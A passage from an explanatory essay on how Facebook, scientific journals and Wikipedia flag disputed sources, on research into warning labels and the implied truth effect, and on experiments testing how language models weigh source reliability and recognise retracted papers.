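Jodi Schneider, who studies information quality at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, doubts that the result generalises from one author's work. The researchers reply that the trials appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. That makes it less likely that a few journals' habits explain the result, but the trials still came from one author. The unflagged papers were by the same author, so anyone who saw one notice and then avoided all of that author's work would have reduced citations in both groups, and the study would not detect this. The study is therefore better evidence that a notice on a particular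 paper has little effect than that public suspicion of an author has none.

An article can also cite a trial to criticize it. Studd and colleagues did not read the thousands of articles that cited the trials, but after scanning some of the titles they thought that most cited the trials as if nothing were wrong. In an earlier case that they checked closely, the vast majority of citations made after the concerns were raised did not mention them.

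Some researchers probably never see the notices. Studd and colleagues wrote in the comments under the article that databases did not index many notices that two publishers had posted on papers' web pages. Another commenter bulk-downloaded the records of 47 retracted papers and found the retractions recorded only in an "article type" field, which did not trigger a warning in the commenter's reference software. Language models also have trouble recognising retracted papers. An agent that ranks evidence by citation count would make this problem worse, because a disputed trial can keep gaining citations long after its journal has warned readers about it.

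### Wikipedia's ratings and tags

Facebook and journals usually deal with one item at a time. Wikipedia's editors often judge a whole publication, so that they don't repeat the same argument whenever someone cites it. Since 2018 they have kept a list of sources they discuss often, with a summary of past discussions. The main ratings are "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated". Editors should almost never use a deprecated source. Wikipedia also has a blacklist, mostly for sites that people have spammed links to.

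These ratings are starting points. Under Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, editors normally still have to consider how much weight to give a generally reliable source and how to describe its statements. A newspaper with a good record on politics may be a poor source on philosophy, and medical claims have to meet a separate standard.

Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/Further classification* lists several reasons a source may be rated "no consensus". It may be good on some topics and bad on others, or mediocre throughout, or editors may have tried to evaluate it and failed to agree. Ratings can also depend on when an article was published. Editors rate CNET, a technology site, generally reliable before October 2020, "no consensus" for the two years after a change of owner, and generally unreliable from November 2022, after it began publishing error-filled articles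 written by AI.

Wikipedia editors may use a "no consensus" source, but they should judge each use separately and look for a better source. They often have to name the source in the text. The advice is the same whether editors agree that a source is mediocre or disagree about how good it is. This is sensible for someone writing an article today, but it doesn't distinguish a moderately reliable source from one whose reliability is unknown. Further evidence could change the assessment of an unknown source much more than that of a moderately reliable one.

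In the mid-2025 version of Wikipedia's perennial sources list, Sky News Australia has a "no consensus" rating, even though editors agreed in a formal discussion in 2022 that additional considerations applied and that nobody should use the channel to support exceptional claims. An editor could perhaps cite its report that a company had launched the blood pressure supplement, but not its report that the supplement could replace prescribed medicine. Software that recorded only the "no consensus" rating would miss that restriction.

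Naming the source in the text changes what the article asserts. "The supplement is selling well" becomes "Sky News Australia reported that the supplement was selling well." This helps readers who know the channel's reputation. Other readers learn where the claim came from but not that editors have doubts about it, so attribution alone is a weak form of flagging.

Wikipedia editors can add the tag "unreliable source?" beside a doubtful citation. According to the tag's documentation, they should first try in good faith to check the source, then give a reason. A separate tag, "disputed – discuss", questions the statement itself and links to the page where editors argue about it. The first tag roughly corresponds to undercutting a source, and the second to rebutting its claim.

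Wikipedia editors should immediately remove a contentious statement about a living person, rather than tag it, if its source is unreliable. They therefore flag ordinary doubts but leave out doubtful claims that could seriously harm someone if wrong, much as an AI system would if it decided when to abstain by weighing the harm a mistake could do.

A standing rating can also go out of date. On the talk page for Wikipedia's perennial sources list, one editor complained that some entries rested on only one or two discussions, or on discussions that had few participants or were more than five or even ten years old. The list includes a reminder that consensus can change, but somebody has to start a new discussion before a rating is revised.

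A publication's rating is a poor guide to any one story. Wikipedia's editors rate the New York Post generally unreliable outside entertainment. An editor following that rating would have been wary of the laptop story on the day it appeared, even without an FBI warning, but the rating would not have helped them find out whether the emails were real.

### Visibility, reversibility, right of reply and deadlines

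| | Facebook's demotion before review | Expression of concern | Wikipedia's ratings and tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Readers see nothing on the post | The notice is public, but databases may omit it | Readers see tags; editors consult the ratings |
| Reversibility | Facebook can lift it but cannot restore the lost audience | The journal can lift or replace it but rarely lifts it | Editors can remove a tag or reopen a discussion |
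| Right of reply | The policy gives no hearing before demotion | Editors can ask authors for information, but authors have no veto | Editors argue in public, and the publisher has no veto |
| Deadline | None in the policy | None | None |

People can challenge how a source is treated only if they know about it. Facebook announced the New York Post demotion, so people could argue about it, but the owner of an ordinary demoted page might never have known. However, a public notice can damage a reputation before anyone has proved anything. In one US case, an author asked a court to make the American Diabetes Association remove four expressions of concern from its journal. The court refused and later dismissed a defamation claim because the notices were statements of opinion.

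Wikipedia's discussions are the most open of the three, but a publisher has little recourse if editors decide against it. In 2024 editors downgraded the Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish advocacy group, to "generally unreliable" on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. When the group condemned the decision, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in such decisions.

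A right of reply can also cause delay if authors keep a paper's status open by never answering. COPE sensibly advises editors not to put off a retraction because authors or institutions are slow or uncooperative.

The right deadline depends on how long people will use the material. A news story may lose most of its audience within a day, so even a short demotion can be close to a permanent one. A visible warning seems the better interim response. Doctors may rely on a trial for years, so keeping it out of a clinic's recommendations for three months does much less harm, as long as somebody looks at it again.

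An AI agent that quietly gives the supplement trial less weight is acting much as Facebook did in 2020. Nobody outside can see the change, the trial's researchers can't respond to it, and it may last indefinitely. A Wikipedia editor who adds a tag records a reason and a date. The agent can easily do the same in its own files and add a date for checking the journal's page again.

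## What do readers infer from a "disputed" label and from its absence?

When a Wikipedia editor tags one citation as doubtful, readers may change their minds about the other citations too. People usually believe a labelled item less, which is called the warning effect. They may also believe unlabelled items more, because they assume someone has checked those and found nothing wrong. This implied truth effect is a problem for any AI system that flags only some of its sources.

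### Two experiments with fake headlines

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) measured the effects of the label and of its absence in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In the summer of 2017 they showed 24 headlines, laid out like Facebook posts, to 5,271 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Twelve were true and twelve came from made-up stories. One group saw no labels, and the other saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", which Facebook was using at the time, on six of the false headlines.

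Participants rated how accurate each headline was. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines averaged 0.220 in the group that saw no labels. In the group that saw labels on some false headlines, false headlines averaged 0.187 with a label and 0.229 without one. True headlines, which never had a label, averaged 0.530 in the first group and 0.542 in the second. After statistical adjustment, labels lowered ratings of the headlines that had them by 0.032 (the warning effect) and raised ratings of the other headlines by 0.011, about a third as much (the implied truth effect).

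Both effects are small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the tag or didn't understand it. When the researchers asked some of the people in the tagged group what it meant for a headline to have no tag, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

The second experiment, in February 2019, used a much more obvious label, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants had all said they might share political content on social media, and this time they reported whether they would consider sharing each headline. Everyone saw 16 false and 16 true headlines. Before starting, they read that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines and how labelling worked in their group. The first group saw no labels. The second saw "FALSE" on 12 of the false headlines. The third saw those labels and also "TRUE" on 12 of the true headlines.

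| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" labels only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |

The "FALSE" label roughly halved people's willingness to share a false story, but people were more willing to share unlabelled false stories when other stories carried the label than when none did. Pennycook and colleagues again estimated that the implied truth effect was about a third as large as the warning effect. For false headlines alone, it was nearly half as large in the raw percentages (6.4 points against 13.7).

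True headlines also gained from having no label. People in the second group would consider sharing 44.5% of them, almost the same percentage as for headlines labelled "TRUE" in the third group. Readers can therefore treat an unlabelled item among labelled ones much as if it had been endorsed.

Adding "TRUE" labels removed the implied truth effect and changed what people thought a missing label meant. In the second group, 38.3% believed that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, compared with 16.0% in the third.

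But people in the third group were less willing to share unlabelled headlines, whether true or false, than people who saw no labels at all. The researchers' model does not predict this difference. They suggest that people choose what to share for reasons besides accuracy, such as what their friends will think of them.

### Why a rational reader makes this inference

Pennycook and colleagues also built a Bayesian model of a reader who doesn't know whether an unlabelled headline passed a check or was never checked. For a simplified version, suppose that half of all claims are true, fact-checkers examine 30% of claims, and 10% of their checks are wrong. Fact-checkers label only the claims they judge false.

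Of every 100 true claims, the fact-checkers examine 30 and mistakenly label 3, which leaves 97 unlabelled. Of every 100 false claims, they examine 30 and correctly label 27, which leaves 73 unlabelled. The chance that an unlabelled claim is true is therefore 97 ÷ (97 + 73), or 0.57, up from 0.50. In general, if h is the share of claims that are true, c the share that fact-checkers examine and e their error rate, then for an unlabelled claim

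belief = h(1 − ce) ÷ [h(1 − ce) + (1 − h)(1 − c(1 − e))].

If fact-checkers examine 90% of claims, belief in an unlabelled claim rises to 0.83. A labelled claim has a 0.10 chance of being true at either rate, because examining more claims doesn't change how often the fact-checkers are right.

If they also label the claims they judge true, an unlabelled claim is one that nobody has examined. At 30% coverage, 70 true and 70 false claims remain unlabelled, so belief in an unlabelled claim stays at 0.50.

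Rand, one of the researchers, calls the inference "perfectly rational" in MIT News' *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news*. In the group that saw only "FALSE" labels, 16 of the 20 unlabelled headlines were true, compared with half of the full set. Participants were therefore right, on average, to trust unlabelled headlines more, but the four false ones also gained trust they didn't deserve.

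Whether labels do harm overall depends on how accurately readers estimate the share of claims that fact-checkers examine. In the simplified model, if fact-checkers examine 30% of claims and readers know this, labels lower readers' average belief in false claims from 0.50 to 0.44, because belief in the labelled ones falls a lot while belief in the rest rises slightly. If readers instead think fact-checkers examine 90%, labels raise their average belief in false claims from 0.50 to 0.63.

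Pennycook and colleagues similarly warn, based on their data, that labelling will increase the average credibility and spread of fake news if fact-checkers label fewer than a third of false headlines. The break-even point is 32% using the second experiment's percentages and about a quarter using the first experiment's estimates. The calculation assumes that the implied truth effect stays the same size as coverage falls. A rational reader who knew that coverage was low would infer less from a missing label, and the researchers accept that the effect may be smaller when people think most headlines go unchecked. The one-third figure is therefore best read as a warning about readers who don't adjust for low coverage.

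Real coverage is probably well below a third, since inventing a story takes far less work than debunking it. Labels also arrive late. Pennycook and colleagues cite a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to tag a story after fact-checkers had disputed it. During that time, the tags on other stories would have made the untagged story seem more credible.

### How general the effect is

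Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, found no significant change in belief in unlabelled headlines when others were labelled. Their May 2017 experiment had 2,994 participants, most of whom saw six false headlines and three true ones. In the groups with labels, four of the false headlines were labelled. Belief in the other two false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when the labels read "Disputed" and by 0.04 when they read "Rated false".

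Those estimates are close to the 0.03 that Pennycook and Rand reported in 2017. But the result for "Disputed" was compatible with anything from a fall of 0.07 to a rise of 0.11, and Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment wasn't precise enough to detect a change as small as 0.03. It therefore doesn't count against the implied truth effect.

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, also found no spillover. They showed nine Facebook posts about COVID-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In two groups, four of the six false posts each came with a short correction from another user. The corrections did not significantly change how believable people found the two uncorrected false posts or the three true ones.

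This is weak evidence against the effect for two reasons. The comments lowered belief in the corrected posts by at most 0.16 points on a four-point scale, and usually by less, so a spillover a third of that size would be very hard to detect. Under the model, readers also have little reason to infer much from a missing comment, because a passing user who corrects one post has not committed to checking the others.

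#### Explaining the policy to readers

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) write in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* that the implied truth effect persists even when a platform explains what its labels mean. They cite only Pennycook and colleagues' paper for this, so the claim rests on that paper's second experiment.

Everyone in that experiment did receive an explanation of the policy, and the effect still appeared. But there was no uninformed group to compare them with, and the explanation may have made the effect larger or smaller. It also gave people a good reason to make the inference, because they read that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. In the simplified model, that rate should raise belief in an unlabelled claim from 0.50 to 0.74.

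If readers are told that coverage is only 5%, their belief should rise only to 0.51. It is unknown whether real readers would adjust that far, because the experiment never varied the coverage figure readers were given.

#### Labels on AI-generated images

Labels on AI-generated content offer a further test. An "AI-Generated" label describes only how someone made an image, not whether the accompanying claim is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge social media posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images.

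The researchers considered whether labels might prompt people to think harder about every post, or only about the labelled ones. They also considered whether people might instead treat a label as a sign that the claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true.

The results mostly fit the last possibility. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But in the groups that saw labels, people were also more likely to doubt true claims with AI images and to accept false claims with human-made ones. They were no more likely to believe true claims with human-made images. Overall, labels made people worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the effect was tiny and barely statistically significant.

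This pattern resembles the implied truth effect, but the readers' inference is much less justified. A genuine photograph can easily accompany a false caption, so the lack of an AI label is poor evidence about the claim. If readers trust a claim more because it lacks an AI label, they will probably do the same when the missing label concerns accuracy.

Readers can also infer too much from the label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that labelling AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered people's ratings by 0.11 points on a six-point scale. People tended to assume that AI had produced the entire story, which the label did not state.

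A label can have limited effects beyond the article it is attached to. For *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) gave a representative sample of 3,861 British adults an article on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. Adding a line stating that ChatGPT had written the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in the policy, but it did not change their support for it or their general worry about online misinformation. Each participant read only one article, so the experiment couldn't show whether unlabelled articles gained credibility.

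Mitrevska and colleagues suggest labelling human-made content as well as AI-made content, so that unlabelled items are less ambiguous. Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" label is the same remedy.

### "Disputed", "false" and other wordings

Clayton and colleagues compared two tags. Without a tag, 29% of participants judged a false headline somewhat or very accurate. The share was 19% with the tag "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" and 16% with "Rated false" by the same two fact-checkers. The difference between the tags is small but statistically reliable.

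The "disputed" label is weaker, probably because it can suggest mixed evidence or legitimate disagreement. That was a flaw when Facebook used it in 2017 on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. The label is accurate for the supplement trial because the journal has not reached a verdict.

This difference affects how much an AI system can learn from these experiments. Nearly all the labelled claims were known falsehoods, so researchers could treat any further fall in belief as an improvement. When a dispute is still open, belief should fall only by a particular amount. In the earlier calculation, the journal's notice should lower belief that the supplement works from 0.66 to 0.50, and even a retraction should lower it only to 0.30. A reader who treats the notice as a "FALSE" label and drops to 0.10 has overreacted badly.

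Clayton and colleagues found that "Rated false" lowers belief more than "Disputed", but it doesn't follow that a chatbot should use stronger language about disputed trials. Their experiment also doesn't show whether "disputed" lowers belief by the right amount when the dispute is real. Testing that would require claims that were unresolved when participants read them and were settled later.

Labels can also include a reason. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw one post with a misleading AI-generated image. Every label they tested lowered belief in the post's claim.

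| Label in the first experiment | Fall in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | 0.14 |
| "False" | 0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | 0.27 |

In the second experiment, a label stating both that AI had generated the image and that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34, the most of any label in that experiment. The two parts of the label did not reinforce each other. Participants gave their opinion of the claim after an unrelated task, so the effect lasted at least briefly. These results do not show how a label affects neighbouring posts, because each participant saw only one post.

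A label also has to attract attention. *Misinformation Warning Labels* (2021) found that tags attached to misleading tweets about COVID-19 vaccines did not stop people from judging the tweets accurate, but covers that hid the tweets until readers clicked through did reduce perceived accuracy. The tags contained more specific information than the covers but had less effect, probably because people skipped them. If the clinic's agent puts the journal's warning in a footnote, many readers may miss it.

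General warnings can make readers doubt true information as well as false. Some of Clayton and colleagues' participants first read advice on spotting fake news, modelled on a message that Facebook had shown its users. The advice lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on the four-point scale and belief in true headlines by 0.12. A chatbot's standing reminder that its sources may be unreliable could well make users doubt the sound trials about as much as the disputed one.

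### Trump's tagged election posts

After the 2020 US presidential election, Twitter attached "disputed" tags to posts in which Donald Trump falsely claimed that he had lost because of fraud. In *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, Blanchar and Norris (2024) showed four of these posts to 1,078 Americans. Half saw all four with tags and half saw them without.

| Group | People | Belief in the claims when tagged |
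|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | 673 | No change |
| Third-party voters and non-voters | 115 | Slightly lower |
| Trump voters | 290 | No significant change |
| Trump voters with high political knowledge | Part of the 290 | Somewhat higher |
| Trump voters who had doubted the fraud claims | Part of the 290 | Higher |

Biden voters already rejected the claims almost unanimously, so the tags had little left to change. The last two rows are more surprising, because the rise in both was about a third of a standard deviation.

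Blanchar and Norris urge caution about that finding. They had expected political knowledge to weaken the tags' effect, not reverse it. The subgroups were small, and after correction for multiple comparisons, the result for knowledgeable Trump voters narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. They are more confident that the tags became less helpful as Trump voters' knowledge increased.

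A reader who thinks Twitter would tag anything Trump posted about the election can rationally ignore a tag, just as a system can ignore a complaint from a company that complains about every rival's trial. A tag could rationally raise a reader's belief in a claim only if the reader thought Twitter was more likely to tag true claims than false ones. Some readers may think so, while others may just resent being told what to believe, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

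Backfires of this kind seem to be rare. In Pennycook and colleagues' first experiment, warnings had about twice as much effect on false headlines that favoured the participant's own side. Clayton and colleagues found that tags were no less effective on stories that suited people's politics. They suggest that participants didn't know most of the headlines and so had little attachment to them. Trump's fraud claims, by contrast, had dominated the news for weeks.

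Familiarity could matter for medical claims too. Someone who has never heard of the blood pressure supplement will probably accept the journal's warning, while a person who has taken it for ten years and knows the trials well may already have an explanation for why the journal is wrong.

### Whose warning it is

Martel and Rand (2023), in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, reviewed the research and concluded that labels generally reduce belief and sharing across party lines, though the size of the effect depends on how platforms apply them and to what. Their *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. According to MIT Sloan, where Rand works, labels worked somewhat better on people who trusted fact-checkers but still reduced belief and sharing among the quarter of participants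 who trusted fact-checkers least.

Those experiments labelled a high proportion of the false posts, which few real platforms do. They are good evidence for the warning effect on labelled posts, but they don't show the net effect of a system that labels only a few false posts.

The evidence on who should issue a warning is mixed. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites one earlier study in which warnings from fact-checkers worked better than those from news media, the public or AI. It also describes how people may judge a warning by whether they trust whoever issued it instead of thinking through the claim. For example, someone who has seen an AI system make an obvious mistake may ignore its later warnings, even the good ones.

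Altay and colleagues discuss studies that kept a correction the same and changed only who it came from. The content usually mattered more than the messenger. In one study, corrections from the World Health Organization and from anonymous Facebook users had similar effects. A meta-analysis comparing different studies found that experts' corrections worked better than other people's, but experts may also write better corrections.

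Altay and colleagues' own experiment fits this. One version of the user comment included a link to a fact check by a news organisation such as the BBC or Reuters, showing its headline and source. Across the three countries, the link did not significantly improve the correction. Participants couldn't click on it, though, so they saw the organisation's name and conclusion without the supporting evidence.

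This suggests that the effect of a chatbot's warning may depend more on the grounds it gives than on the chatbot's authority. "The journal has questioned this trial's data" gives users something to check, works even for people who have little faith in chatbots, and makes clear that the warning comes from the journal.

### When an assistant flags only some of its citations

Suppose the chatbot's answer about the supplement cites ten papers and flags one because its journal has issued an expression of concern. The user may reasonably conclude that the chatbot checked all ten and found a problem with only one. That conclusion is wrong if the chatbot found the notice by chance, while reading a news story about that trial, and never checked the other nine.

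The absence of a label could mislead users if the chatbot checks only some papers. Suppose it cites 1,000 papers, of which 200 are disputed. It looks up the status of only 300, including 60 of the disputed ones, and a lookup finds 90% of disputes. It will flag 54 papers. Of the 946 it doesn't flag, 146 are disputed, or about 15%. A user who assumes that it looked up every paper would put that share at about 2%.

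An assistant may produce a stronger implied truth effect than a social media feed. People know that Facebook did not write or choose most of what it shows them, but a chatbot selects its own citations, so users may take a citation as a sign of quality before they see any flags. This is a guess, because the experiments tested headlines and posts, not citations in a chatbot's answer.

The chatbot can copy Pennycook and colleagues' remedy by marking the papers it has checked as well as those that are disputed. It shouldn't mark checked papers "TRUE", because it knows only that it looked for a notice on a certain date and found none. A trial with no notice can still be wrong, and it may also be disputed, as Bolland and colleagues' case showed.

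Marking the checked papers has a drawback if some remain unchecked. In the second headline experiment, people became less willing to share unlabelled true stories once other stories had "TRUE" labels. Users might likewise become too wary of a sound new trial because the chatbot had not checked it.

The chatbot would do better to check every paper it cites. Looking up ten papers is a small job for software, whereas fact-checkers can't examine every Facebook post. If the chatbot in the example looked up all 1,000 papers, only 20 of the 820 unflagged ones would be disputed, so the user's assumption would be correct.

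Even a chatbot that checks every source must decide what to flag. Pennycook and colleagues worry that labels on blatantly false stories make subtler material, such as slanted reporting of real events, look more credible. Similarly, if the chatbot flags only formal notices, an unflagged trial with 20 patients and no control group may look sound by comparison. The chatbot should mention those weaknesses too, or at least say that it checked only for notices.

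The clinic's guidance sheet carries the same risk, and more people will rely on it. A nurse who sees one entry marked "under investigation" may assume someone has recently checked all the others. If the agent has checked only the supplement trial, the sheet should make that clear.

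## What do current AI systems do with disputed sources?

An assistant that checks every paper it cites can still make poor use of what it finds. With the supplement trial, it might miss the journal's notice, read it but answer just as confidently, or become less confident without telling the user why. Experiments on language models have found all three failures, and each needs a different remedy.

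### Recognising the better source and relying on it

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree. For example, one source might report that a crate is in warehouse A and another that it is in warehouse B. The prompt also gives both sources' records, in this case that later checks confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports but only four of the other's.

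The researchers then swapped the two records and kept everything else the same. They measured

swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it.

A model that ignores the records scores 0, and one that always follows the better record scores 100 percentage points. In a separate request, the researchers asked which source had the better record. That question has a right answer, whereas the choice between A and B has none because the scenario doesn't establish where the crate is.

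The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most closely matched scenarios. The last two columns show how much the models' choices changed when the reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one, and when the order of the reports in the prompt changed.

| Model | Recognised the better source | Swap effect (points) | Separate observations (points) | Text order (points, either direction) |
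|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 8.2 |

All eight models nearly always identified the better source, but they differed widely in how much they relied on it. GPT-6 Sol followed the better record every time. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the records made no overall difference to its choices. The same swap shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 points, as would happen if it followed the better record in a third of the scenarios and something else in the rest.

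Misreading the records doesn't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source under both arrangements, its swap effect was still 0.7. Newer models don't always do better. GPT-6 Sol relied on the records far more than its predecessor GPT-5.4, but Qwen3.8-27B relied on them less than the two older Qwen models of the same size.

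On a question with two possible answers, a source that is right four times out of eight is no better than a coin toss. If nothing else separates the reports and we take the other source's record at face value, the other source's report has a 7 in 8 chance of being true. A model that must choose should therefore pick that report every time, as GPT-6 Sol did.

But a forced choice doesn't show how confident the model is. A model would score 100 whether it gave the better source's report a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. With the supplement trial, the right response to the notice is to lower belief from 0.66 to 0.50, and a perfect swap effect doesn't show that a model could do that. A poor track record also differs from an open dispute, because the record is a known fact about the source, while the journal's notice raises a concern that may prove unfounded.

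### Copies, text order and the effect of a better prompt

GPT-5.4 made little use of track records but responded strongly to whether reports came from separate observations, which is also sensible to consider.

Zhang and colleagues examined this more closely by adding reports one step at a time. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report moved choices by 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same report moved them by 5.7. When the second speaker gave a separate observation instead, choices moved by 58.7 points. This is roughly the right pattern for the supplement, where a press release about the trial should add almost nothing and an independent trial should add a lot.

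The same model did much worse on text order. Its choices shifted by 43.7 points depending on which report came first in the prompt, although the order was unrelated to which was true. If the clinic's agent used such a model, its assessment of the supplement might depend on whether the search tool listed the journal's notice above or below the trial.

These scores apply to one arrangement of the evidence and can change under another. GPT-6 Sol barely responded to separate observations in the main test but moved by 42.3 points in the step-by-step version. Anyone choosing a model for the clinic should test it on prompts like the clinic's own.

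The prompt can also change how much a model relies on a track record. The researchers tested three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios with extra text that contained no new evidence. One version restated the relevant facts about each source in prose. Another listed the same facts in a ledger organised by source. A third used the ledger and added a general rule for weighing evidence, without giving away an answer.

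| Prompt | Swap effect, Qwen3.5-27B | Swap effect, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and weighting rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped both models, but the rule helped much more. The tidier layout made little difference to how much they relied on track records. So a model may have the information that a trial is in question and still need an explicit instruction to use it when answering.

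The smaller Qwen3.5-9B responded differently. Its swap effect never rose above 0.6 points, although the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports had separate origins. It also became more sensitive to text order under every version with added text, but for the two larger models, even irrelevant filler of similar length reduced the influence of text order, in one case from 41.8 points to 16.0. A developer who sees a prompt improve one model's answers therefore can't assume that it will improve another's, or that the wording of the rule caused the improvement.

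These differences nearly disappeared when the researchers added a trusted record that settled the question. All eight models in the table then answered correctly at least 96.8% of the time. An unresolved dispute has no such record, so a model's accuracy on settled questions is a poor guide to how it will handle unresolved ones.

### Official sources, repetition and the option not to answer

The type of source also affects models' answers. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, such as a date of birth. They recorded the probability a model gave each answer when the tables had no sources, then attributed the tables to made-up sources and measured how much the probability changed. If attributing one table to a government agency and the other to a social media user raised the probability of the agency's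 answer from 0.50 to 0.65, the preference for the agency would be 0.15.

The models largely agreed in ranking government agencies first, newspapers next, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

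The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' answers favoured the same source as their behaviour did, and more strongly, but in 38 the answers showed a significant preference for the other source. Asking a chatbot which source is more credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict whose claims it will repeat.

Preferring institutional sources is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known. It would steer a chatbot away from anonymous praise for a supplement seller. It helps less with the disputed trial, because the same journal published both the trial and the notice.

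When Schuster and colleagues repeated the claim from the less credible source, models could switch to it despite ranking its source lower. Extra training reduced this bias toward repeated claims by up to 79.2% and preserved at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. Without a correction like this, a company could push a chatbot toward favoring its supplement by filling the search results with copies of one press release.

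The researchers then added the option "Can't be answered". This was arguably the best choice, because the models had too little information to decide between the equally plausible tables. Most models still answered most of the time. Before any sources appeared, Qwen2.5-32B gave the option an average probability of 59.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B gave it 1.5% and two OLMo-2 models gave it 0.2%. Adding sources made little difference for most models. Of the rest, some became more willing to answer and others less.

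All 13 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, from families released in 2024 and 2025, and they are well behind current systems. The later Qwen3.5-27B hardly responded to a repeated report in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, so the weakness may be shrinking, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly.

### Finding out that a paper is in trouble

The scenarios above put everything the model needed into its prompt. With a real paper, the system first has to learn that a problem exists. Thelwall's three offline models missed at least 82% of the 161 prominent retractions, and when a model did recognise one, its detailed explanation was usually wrong. For example, Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a superconductivity paper to fabricated data and poor reproducibility, but the journal's notice concerned the origin of the materials, the data processing and the reliability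 of the electrical measurements.

All three models recognised the same 14 retracted papers, whereas by guessing they would have agreed on fewer than one. False claims of retraction were rare, making up roughly 0.1% of the usable answers in a comparison set of about 34,000 articles. Some of these claims came with an invented retraction notice that gave a journal, a volume number and a list of supposedly plagiarised articles. A chatbot that repeated such a notice would be telling the user about a dispute that does not exist.

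An offline model's "yes" is thus much more informative than its "no". Suppose journals have retracted 100 of 10,000 papers, and a model recognises 18% of those, as the best of the three did, but wrongly names 0.1% of the rest. It would report about 28 retractions, of which 18 would be real. Among the papers it described as not retracted, 0.8% would have been retracted, compared with 1% of all 10,000. The "no" therefore provides almost no information, for the same reason that a missing Community Note doesn't.

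A model can't make up for this by judging papers itself if it finds fault with nearly all of them, because it then can't pick out the ones that deserve a notice. Thelwall asked the models whether articles contained clear errors in their research methods. Gemma 3 reported such errors in at least 97% of the articles it judged from each journal, and GPT OSS 120B reported them in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. A spot check found that some of the alleged errors were not errors and others were trivial.

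Models do far better when a source's status is stated explicitly. Three articles in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and models given the full text recognised them in eight of nine attempts. The larger models in Gracia's study were similarly successful with labelled corrections. *Dead Science Walking* points out that a system can't downweight retracted evidence if nothing in its input records the retraction.

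#### Web search and expressions of concern

A chatbot with web search can look for that information, but it might not do so. Thelwall's warning about retractions applies only to models that cannot, or do not, check online, and Thelwall did not test how often connected models check. The wording of the search also matters. Chauhan's *Dead Science Walking* argues that a query about a hypothesis tends to match abstracts that support it better than records of failed effects. A search for "supplement blood pressure" may likewise find the trial but miss the notice. Searching for the trial's title with "expression of concern" should work better if the publisher has made the notice easy to find.

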